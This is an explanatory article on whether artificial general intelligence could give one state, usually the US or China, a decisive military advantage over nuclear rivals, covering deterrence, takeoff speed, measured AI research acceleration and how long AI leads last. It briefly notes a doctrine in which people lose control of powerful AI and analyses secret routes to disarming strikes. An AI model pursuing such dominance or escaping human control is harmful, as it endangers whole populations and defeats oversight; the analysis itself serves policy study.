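# Would AGI Give One Country Decisive Military Advantage? Where Defense Scholars and Proponents Disagree

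## The claim, its critics and the steps from AI to dominance

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best human experts in virtually every field. Since 2023, AI researchers, strategists and scholars of war have argued about what would happen if one country built such systems well ahead of the others. Some think that country could gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. Many specialists in war and deterrence doubt it. The debate is nearly always about the United States and China.

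Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle to dominance. Deterrence means convincing an adversary not to act because the action would fail or do it more harm than good. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. Governments protect that ability by making some of their weapons hard to find or destroy. The United States has bombers and keeps missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. If enough weapons would survive to devastate the attacker, striking first is suicidal, however large the attacker's own arsenal.

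Wealth does not overcome this. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a lawyer and former White House technology official, discussed this in a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy noted that the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries have little ability to force its government to concede on things it cares about.

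### What proponents claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the claim in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He argued that a country with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, and could make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade. Robots would then automate physical labor, so the country could also outproduce everyone else, its economy perhaps growing by tens of percent a year. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the American-led coalition's technical edge over Iraq in 1991.

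A country with that kind of superiority could still face nuclear retaliation. Aschenbrenner argues that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents" because the leader could probably find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. He lists technologies that might make this possible, including better sensors, tiny drones and missile defenses, but does not estimate how likely such a strike would be to succeed.

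The essay makes two arguments, which differ in how quickly a lead in AI becomes a military advantage. In the slower one, a couple of years' lead gives the front-runner time to invent new weapons and build them in quantity. In the faster one, AI improves so rapidly that a few months separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones, and the first superintelligences might win before anyone has deployed them widely, for instance by hacking. Aschenbrenner is more guarded about the faster argument, which he qualifies with "plausible" and "perhaps". Critics need to distinguish the two because objections about factories and procurement apply mostly to the slower one.

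In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) divide the advantage into two tiers. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the winner's will. They compare a sole owner of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but qualify their claims throughout with "may", "could" and "might".

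Both texts accept the claim but disagree about policy. Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its democratic allies to win the race by a comfortable margin. Hendrycks and colleagues expect any attempt to gain a monopoly to provoke rivals into sabotaging the project, by cyberattack or even by strikes on data centers. They want governments to turn that threat into a stable deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

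*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of views the dominance doctrine and cites Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as sources for it. The paper also describes an extinction doctrine, whose adherents expect equally powerful AI but think people will lose control of it, and a replacement doctrine, whose adherents expect AI to automate a great deal of work without giving any state the means to prevail over all others. Many experts do not commit to just one of the three.

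### Who doubts it, and what they doubt

The skeptics make different arguments. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, grants in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that AGI would bring real military advantages. But he argues that they are easy to overstate, that going first gains less than people expect, and that battlefield victory need not bring political control. Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, puts the chance of AGI near zero in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). He holds that humans will continue to supply the judgment behind military decisions, including the goals and values. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence, because an attacker would have to disable a rival's whole deterrent at once while the rival was responding.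 They add that very fast AI progress could change their answer.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes six more authors, not all of whom are skeptics. The volume comes from RAND, a policy research organization, and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues directly against the claim. He says that to undo the nuclear revolution, AGI would have to give its owner either a successful disarming strike or a near-perfect defense, and that neither is likely. He worries more about AGI putting biological and chemical weapons within reach of individuals and small groups.

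Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, leaves open what AGI could do but argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about it than on the facts, so a government that is ahead should avoid overselling the technology to a nervous rival. Sarah Kreps, also a political scientist, sees the danger in a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is closer to the proponents on how powerful AI will become, and warns that a state might strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralize its deterrent. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, expect the major powers to reach each milestone too close together for any of them to exploit a lead.

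Events could weaken Lindsay's position more easily than any of the others. A year after that essay, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Fearon's argument is less tied to timing. It uses "AGI" for everything from present systems to superintelligence, and Fearon says it does not depend critically on when the stronger kinds appear. Weisiger takes no view on timing and considers only what would follow from AGI.

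The exchange spans only a few years. Edward Geist, a RAND scholar on whom Fearon draws, published a book-length analysis of AI and nuclear war, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, in 2023. Aschenbrenner's essays came out in June 2024, and that November a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* followed in March 2025, and several of the scholarly replies appeared between September and November. Both sides continued the debate in 2026. In June, Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argued that a large AI lead could weaken the restraint that mutual assured destruction has put on great powers since the late 1950s. In August, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington defense think tank CNAS, took a middle position, arguing that a state with AGI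 would still have to convert it into wealth and power, and that this might sometimes fail. In October, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) restated the worry about a decisive advantage and cited Fearon as a dissenter.

### Four meanings of "decisive"

Part of the disagreement is over definitions. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as enough superiority, technological or otherwise, to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's entry on the term keeps that sense but adds that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction, since the winner might have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says a state has the advantage only if it gets its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and keeps that position indefinitely.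 To reach that position, the state would first have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level.

Other writers mean a weaker form of advantage. Some mean the ability to launch a disarming first strike, which would destroy or disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. A state could have that ability and never dare to use it, or use it and then fail to govern the defeated country. Conventional superiority is weaker still, because the leading state wins on the battlefield, at sea and in cyberspace but every country keeps its nuclear weapons.

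The weakest sense of decisive advantage, bargaining leverage, is also the hardest to define. Fearon compares intense conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skillful side tended to win. He compares such conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, so a weaker state that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger one. An AGI-equipped country might therefore get its way more often over marginal territory without being able to threaten a nuclear rival's survival. Winter-Levy complained to 80,000 Hours that the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" lumps many such things together.

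Fearon disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues less than it seems. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI could enable military dominance, while Fearon denies that reaching AGI first would bring a discontinuous leap in classical military advantage. But the lower tier of dominance described in *Superintelligence Strategy* leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and Fearon allows that one-sided AGI cyber capabilities could greatly empower conventional operations, at least in the short run. Their views on wars against countries without nuclear weapons are therefore fairly similar.

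The two sides do disagree about the upper tier, but less than their wording suggests. "Could" and "not likely" are both true of an event with a one-in-ten chance. Their disagreement is then over how much a government should do about a possibility of that size. Hendrycks and colleagues think it is enough to make rivals contemplate sabotage, while Fearon thinks it is too small to justify panic, intensive arms racing or preemptive attack.

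### Opponents of the race who grant the premise

Opposing an AGI race does not necessarily mean rejecting the claim. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing while assuming, explicitly for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The paper states two conditions for that assumption to be true.

The first condition is that superintelligence raises military capability extremely rapidly or discontinuously. Military advantage is relative, so if the gains came gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity, or see the danger coming and interfere. The second condition is that superintelligence undermines existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly.

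Katzke and Futerman argue that if both premises are true, racing looks terrible. A rival about to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it is finished. Developers are also most likely to lose control of the system when they move fast enough to gain a decisive lead. Whoever did control it would hold unprecedented power at home. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Skeptics who oppose the race mostly do so because they expect the military advantage to be small, whereas Katzke and Futerman oppose it because of the dangers a decisive advantage would create.

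Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, they argue, countries will take large risks to preserve their ability to strike back, and everyone will be in danger no matter who wins.

Elsewhere the premise goes in with less ceremony. Much thinking about AI policy, as Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, observes, simply assumes that a sufficient AI lead would allow world domination. A game-theory paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), shows what the assumption does to a model. For a nuclear standoff, let V be the value of victory, π the chance that a first strike succeeds, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I a cost the attacker pays either way. Striking breaks even when

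πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the threshold is V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

An attack makes sense only if victory is worth more than V*. With a 90 percent chance of success, D of 100 and I of 1, V* is about 12. If the damage, D, doubles, V* rises to about 23. More destructive weapons therefore make a first strike less attractive, which is the logic of deterrence.

In the same paper's model of an AGI race, the threshold does not depend on D. Expecting a worse catastrophe makes neither side more reluctant to deploy, because waiting does not make the catastrophe less likely and the loser cannot retaliate. The loser's inability to retaliate follows from the model's assumption that the first state to attain AGI, if the system serves its interests, dominates the other absolutely and in every domain. Someone persuaded by Fearon would put the second strike back into the payoffs, and the result would no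 longer follow automatically.

### From an AI lead to political control

For an AI lead to end in domination of the kind Bostrom defined, a sequence of things has to happen:

1. AI improves fast. Once AI does most of the research that improves AI, a small gap in time becomes a large gap in ability.
2. The lead lasts. Rivals fail to copy, steal or independently reach the same capability before the leader can use it.
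3. The lead becomes machines. Factories turn designs into sensors, drones and interceptors in numbers that matter.
4. Armed forces absorb them, which means testing, training, new doctrine and new organization.
5. The leading state neutralizes nuclear retaliation, by destroying a rival's weapons, cutting them off from command or stopping them in flight.
6. Leaders act. Someone in office stakes the country on a capability that nobody could fully test, or makes a threat that the rival believes.
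7. Victory yields political control over people who may go on resisting.

Conventional superiority requires only the first four. Amadori and colleagues, drawing on proponents' own statements, describe the dominance doctrine in just three steps: automated research produces an insurmountable lead in AI, that lead produces a strategic advantage, and the advantage neutralizes opponents. Neither military organization nor the resolve of individual leaders is a separate step. Weisiger, Winter-Levy and Lalwani base much of their argument on those two factors, so the two camps are often arguing about different parts of the sequence.

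The sequence also has shortcuts. In Aschenbrenner's faster version, superhuman hacking could disable a rival's forces with little new hardware and little time for armies to reorganize. A threat might also work where an attack would be too risky. Objections to the route through robot factories do not by themselves refute these shortcuts.

Multiplying probabilities across a long list of steps can also mislead. If each of the seven steps has an 80 percent chance, the chance of all seven is about 21 percent; at 95 percent each, it is about 70 percent. The multiplication is sound only if each figure assumes that every earlier step has already happened as proponents expect, and people are bad at making that assumption intuitively. Someone who thinks armies are slow to change, for example, is picturing armies without a superintelligent staff to plan the change. How much difference such a staff would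 make depends heavily on how fast AI improves and what rivals manage to do in the meantime.

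## How fast AI improves compared with how fast rivals adapt

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the effect of a very fast takeoff on nuclear deterrence depends on whether AI progress becomes usable advantage faster than the threatened states adapt. However impressive the technology is, the leader can act against a rival in ways it couldn't before only if the advantage arrives before the rival adapts, and it may lose that ability later.

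The comparison works as a subtraction:

window = (time to notice + time to respond) − time to field

Time to field is the time from the leader's breakthrough until its forces can use the new capability. The rival's response time is also measured from the breakthrough, and it includes the time the rival takes to notice what has happened. Suppose the rival notices after 12 months and needs 18 more to respond, for a total of 30. If the leader takes 12 months to field the capability, it has an 18-month window before the rival is ready. If it takes 36 months, it has no window, because the rival is ready six months earlier.

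A country can gain a temporary advantage because its rival adapts slowly, just as it can because its own AI improves quickly. Winter-Levy cites the Cold War, when the US Navy was for a time quite good at tracking Soviet submarines. Geography helped, since the submarines had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but the Soviet Union was also slow to make them quieter and to change how it used them. The US advantage lasted for years without any sudden leap in technology. It was never large enough for a disarming strike, so how long an advantage lasts matters less than what the leader can do in that time.

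AI research is also only one part of the time to field. Take the 36-month case again, and suppose that research accounts for 24 months and building, testing and training for the other 12. If AI speeds up the research and nothing else, the rival's 30 months compare as follows:

| Research speed-up | Research | Building, testing and training | Time to field | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 12 months | 36 months | None |
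| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| 3 times | 8 months | 12 months | 20 months | 10 months |
| 6 times | 4 months | 12 months | 16 months | 14 months |

In this example, even instant research could not extend the window past 18 months, because the other work still takes a year. But small speed-ups still matter a good deal, since making research a third faster would eliminate the rival's six-month margin.

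These numbers are invented, and they favor the leader because they hold the rival's response time fixed. If the rival's own AI halved that time to nine months, the leader would need research to go almost three times as fast before any window opened. Many responses also need no advanced technology. Writing about nuclear forces, Winter-Levy argues that a threatened state often has cheap ways to make an attacker less sure of success, and can use them without being at the technological frontier. If the response takes one month, the 12-month leader's window shrinks from 18 months to one, and the leader's advantage then depends almost entirely on how soon the rival notices.

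### How AI could speed up its own development

An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress driven by AI doing AI research. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes how one might happen. AI first helps human researchers write code and set up experiments, then does the work of a junior engineer, and later that of a mid-level one. By then, existing data centers could run the equivalent of millions of competent engineers. Probably fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI, so each would have perhaps a hundred or more assistants. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who look for still better algorithms.

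The returns to research determine whether this loop speeds up or slows down. Improvements get harder to find, so each doubling in the quality of the algorithms takes more work than the last. But each doubling also lets a fixed stock of chips run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling therefore arrives sooner than the last one did if it takes less than twice as much work as the last, and later if it takes more.

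Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each doubling needs 1.6 times the work of the last, the time per doubling falls by a fifth each round, and five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, take about 20 months. If each needs 2.5 times the work, the time per doubling rises by a quarter each round, and the same improvement takes about 49 months. Researchers have tried to use the history of algorithmic progress to estimate how much more work each doubling needs. According to 80,000 Hours, it could be more than twice the work of the last, which would slow progress, but there is a good chance that it is less than twice, which would speed progress up.

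The main objection is that researchers need computing power as well as ideas. They have to test what they think of, experiments and training runs take time, and chips do not multiply just because there are more researchers to use them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labor and computing power for experiments matter equally:

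speed of software progress ∝ √(research labor × computing power for experiments)

With computing power fixed, a hundred times the labor makes software progress only ten times as fast. Even this estimate may be too high, because extra labor always helps in the model, but researchers in a real laboratory who are all waiting for the same chips might add almost nothing.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that automated research would make software progress three to six times as fast. In Cotra's model, that speedup would take nine to 36 times as much labor, which is less than the hundred assistants per researcher described above would supply. AI also improves because companies train their models on more chips each year. If software has supplied half to two-thirds of past progress, and the number of chips keeps growing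 at its past rate, Eth and Davidson's estimate implies that AI as a whole would improve roughly two to four times as fast.

Davidson, of the research institute Forethought, reached a similar figure in March 2025. He thought the most likely result was three years of AI progress in one year, but that ten was possible. The number of AI models that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled every year, so three years of such progress would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million, and they would also be more capable. 80,000 Hours notes that three years is longer than the time between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.

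Others expect a slower process that depends mostly on hardware. AI companies spend their revenue on chips, the chips run more AI workers, and those workers earn more revenue. This loop has firmer evidence than the algorithmic one, and it may already be under way. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Much of that acceleration comes from Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year, becoming a larger part of the total relative to OpenAI, which has been growing three- to fourfold. This shift makes total revenue grow faster even if neither company's growth rate rises.

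People who expect the algorithmic loop to dominate tend to foresee an intelligence explosion lasting three to 12 months. Those who stress chips and robots, many of them economists, foresee a gradual acceleration over five to 20 years. A rival that needs 30 months to notice and respond could do so twice in five years and eight times in 20, but not even once in 12 months. 80,000 Hours reports that experts give the intelligence-explosion argument a 40 to 60 percent chance of being broadly correct, but see only about a 10 percent chance that AI will become vastly more capable than people within two years of AGI.

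### The evidence from late 2026

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, including test results for unreleased models. It concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though less of the initial pickup in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

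The published case depends heavily on one measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, making its recent growth look steeper than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

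Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require each researcher to do about ten days' work in a day, according to a rough estimate by Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra calculates that software would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, since chips supply the rest of the progress, and uses a range of two to three to allow for some uncertainty about AI's share. Labor would then have to speed up by the square of that, four to nine times, because computing power for experiments has not kept pace. Faster researchers also use up the easy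 improvements sooner, so holding the new pace takes still more labor, which brings the total to roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, estimated the speed-up at about twelvefold.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate to make a forecast. Their group, the AI Futures Project, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027. They estimate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which roughly corresponds to 80 percent of METR's acceleration. By the arithmetic above, software would be improving a little more than twice as fast as before. That is not far below the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range, even though people still do part of the research.

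All the update's authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods to reach these dates. Extending the recent trend in the quality of AI's research judgment, with no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027. Extending what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold estimate, but a later date when the runs must also match a much smaller speed-up in May.

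The rough agreement between these methods is weaker support than it appears, because they have a lot in common. METR's report was the largest single influence on the forecast, and several of the calculations start from Anthropic's own figures. The forecast also changed very quickly. Three months earlier, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that the group's dates had barely moved. Even the group's most aggressive model at that time put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November at less than 4 percent.

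Google had reached a different conclusion about its own research in its October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, which found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, according to the same article.

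Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, sounded less reserved in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). His claim and the October finding could both be true. AI could be contributing a great deal while the overall pace stays the same, if its help mostly offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Google DeepMind may also have sped up since October. His remark came with no measurement that could show which explanation is right.

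Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is more doubtful about what comes next. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. His median date for full automation was 2040. The AI Futures Project considers a similar outcome about two to three times as likely, with a deadline one year earlier. Erdil's estimate is still high by the standards of military planning. Lalwani argued that governments should take a fast takeoff seriously even if they think it is unlikely.

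### Why the measurements disagree

METR and Google could both be right, since they examined different companies and looked at different things. METR's headline figure is the rate at which test scores rise, while Google's finding concerns the whole research process, from idea to finished model. A company could automate most of its coding and still wait just as long for training runs.

Outsiders disagree about the pace of AI progress partly because some models are unreleased. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. Including the internal models makes that argument hard to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9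 times.

The size of the measured change also depends on the baseline. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures that seemed to begin in 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it already includes most of that earlier gain. Comparing late 2026 with 2023 would show a larger change, while comparing it with early 2026 might show a smaller one.

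The AI Futures Project's results also seem to conflict because they measure different things. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and a July update raised this to about 75 percent. In November the group said reality was five months ahead of the scenario. The earlier figures average many measures of progress, whereas the November one compares only how much AI is speeding up research. AI could be speeding up research more than the scenario predicted even while average progress lags behind it, although the two measures should converge before long if the speed-up is real.

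For military purposes, the most important limitation is the kind of task measured. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI cautions that work whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much. A computer can verify answers in mathematics and programming, but a military may have no safe way to check whether a blurred shape on a satellite image is a missile launcher or a decoy. So a doubling in the pace of AI research does not imply that militaries will develop weapons twice as fast, let alone field them twice as fast.

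METR's finding still deserves more weight than the forecasts people have built on it, because it measures something that has already happened. It is also hard to reconcile with the extreme skeptical position that AI cannot noticeably speed up AI research. The open question about takeoff is how far the acceleration will go before a shortage of chips or good ideas slows it.

### What a rival can see

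In the window formula, a month of secrecy helps the leader exactly as much as a month of faster engineering. Winter-Levy distinguished between advances that rivals would see and advances that they might miss. Governments already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can digest. If new AI suddenly made much better use of that material, nothing physical would change, and other states might not notice. By contrast, rivals would see a country filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defense system, and they would have time to prepare.

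Two more invented cases show how large the difference can be. In the first, the leader needs six months to put better analysis into use. The rival finds out 18 months after the leader starts and needs another 18 months to respond, so the window is 30 months. In the second, the leader spends four years building an undersea sensor network. The rival spots the ships and factories after six months, takes 18 months to respond, and is ready two years before the network is finished.

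An attacker that relied only on preparations it could hide would probably be able to find fewer targets. Better analysis of existing satellite photographs could help find missiles on trucks, but seawater blocks most of the signals that would reveal a submarine, so tracking a whole fleet would probably require new sensors in the water. An attacker that needed to find both could keep its analysis secret, but not its sensors. A cyberattack on command networks is easier to hide than a sensor network, although it usually requires continuous access to those networks, which the defender may discover.

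A secret advantage is also more useful for a surprise attack than for bargaining. To coerce a rival, a government has to convince it that the threat is real, but if the government demonstrates its new system, the rival learns what to fix. The leader could win by threats alone, as some proponents expect, only if its capability still worked after the rival had learned about it.

Experience in 2026 suggests that a rival could be late to notice the AI lead itself. Professional forecasters with public data put very low odds on a speed-up that METR then found under way. People inside a company can also be unsure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In early November Anthropic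 told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, going by METR's report, thought it already had.

On the other hand, the information was public once METR published it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) appeared the same day, and any foreign government could read it. American AI companies publish test results, sell access to their models and file documents with regulators, so a rival does not need spies to learn roughly how they are doing. But a classified program that applied the same models to intelligence analysis would publish nothing. A rival might therefore know that the United States had better AI without knowing what its armed forces were doing with it.

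A government in that position can disperse its weapons and build more of them as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, without waiting for proof. This removes the delay in noticing a breakthrough and may prevent the rival from ever having a window of advantage. Winter-Levy thinks such precautions would help deterrence survive but would also bring an expensive arms race and a greater risk of accidents. A state that cannot see its rival's progress may also respond to a breakthrough that never happened. Lalwani advised governments to hire people who understand AI and have them talk with nuclear specialists, so that officials recognize a fast takeoff early.

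A rival could also respond faster by stealing the technology. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. The rival would then get the same research speed-up as the leader, provided it had enough chips to run what it stole.

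## How long a lead in AI lasts

Many skeptics expect a lead in AI to erode because rivals will hire people who know the methods, copy what the leader publishes or sells, and steal some of the rest. They expect rivals to reach the same capability some months later, much as happened with earlier general-purpose technologies. Many proponents expect the lead to compound, as better AI speeds up research and pays for more chips.

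Both could be right about the same race, since a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. At any given time, closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If the length doubled every month instead, the leader's models could handle tasks about 21 times as long as those of a follower still 4.4 months behind.

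### How far behind the followers are

Estimates of the current lag differ because they compare different models on different tests. Epoch AI has used its capabilities index to compare Chinese models with American ones and, separately, open-weight models with closed ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of that index for hacking skills. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, combined 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private. The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which identified the day a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score.

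| Source | Who trails whom | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models behind American ones, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models behind closed ones, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Best open-weight model (Chinese), December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model, December 3, 2026 | 177 days |
| Barry | Best open-weight model on hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
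| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The Chinese model at the top of Raschka's open-weight ranking is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. Its score did not change between those dates, but on this measure a released model's lag grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it. A single reading can therefore make a follower look closer or further behind than it usually is.

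The lag is longer on private tests, probably because developers can tune their models to public test questions. It also seems to be longer for hacking, which matters more to armed forces than most of what general benchmarks cover.

The estimated length of a lead in months depends on how it is measured. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of eight points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI equates that gap to four months, which is how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score. Closed models may have improved unusually fast since then. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace the open model would need almost seven months to reach today's best score.

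Percentages are even harder to interpret. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 in December and the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. That difference of about 8 percent corresponds to a lead of three months.

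All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, the American lead is probably longer than the public figures show. Even so, a measured lead of three to seven months is much shorter than the one to three years Aschenbrenner had in mind, and it would have to grow for his slower argument to work.

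### How followers keep up

China has stayed within months of the United States partly by using American technology. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The American-derived part comes from smuggled chips, espionage, researchers who return from abroad, training environments bought from American suppliers, and American models.

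They pay particular attention to distillation, training one model on the output of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can be much cheaper than working out how to get such answers independently. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents found that Chinese organizations were using increasingly sophisticated versions of the method (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

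Distillation can keep a follower close to the leader, but on its own it is a poor way to overtake, because the stronger model has to exist first. It also requires access to that model. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defenses against distillation, and a government that took over the leading project could stop selling the best models. The present gap developed while the leader offered its models to the public, so it may be a poor guide to a race in which the leader keeps them secret.

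For this reason tilmanr and Schaeffer think people should ask how the gap would change if American companies deliberately slowed down, instead of the usual question about how many months it is. If most of China's progress is homegrown, China would catch up and might pass them. If most of it comes from American models, a slowdown in the United States would slow China too.

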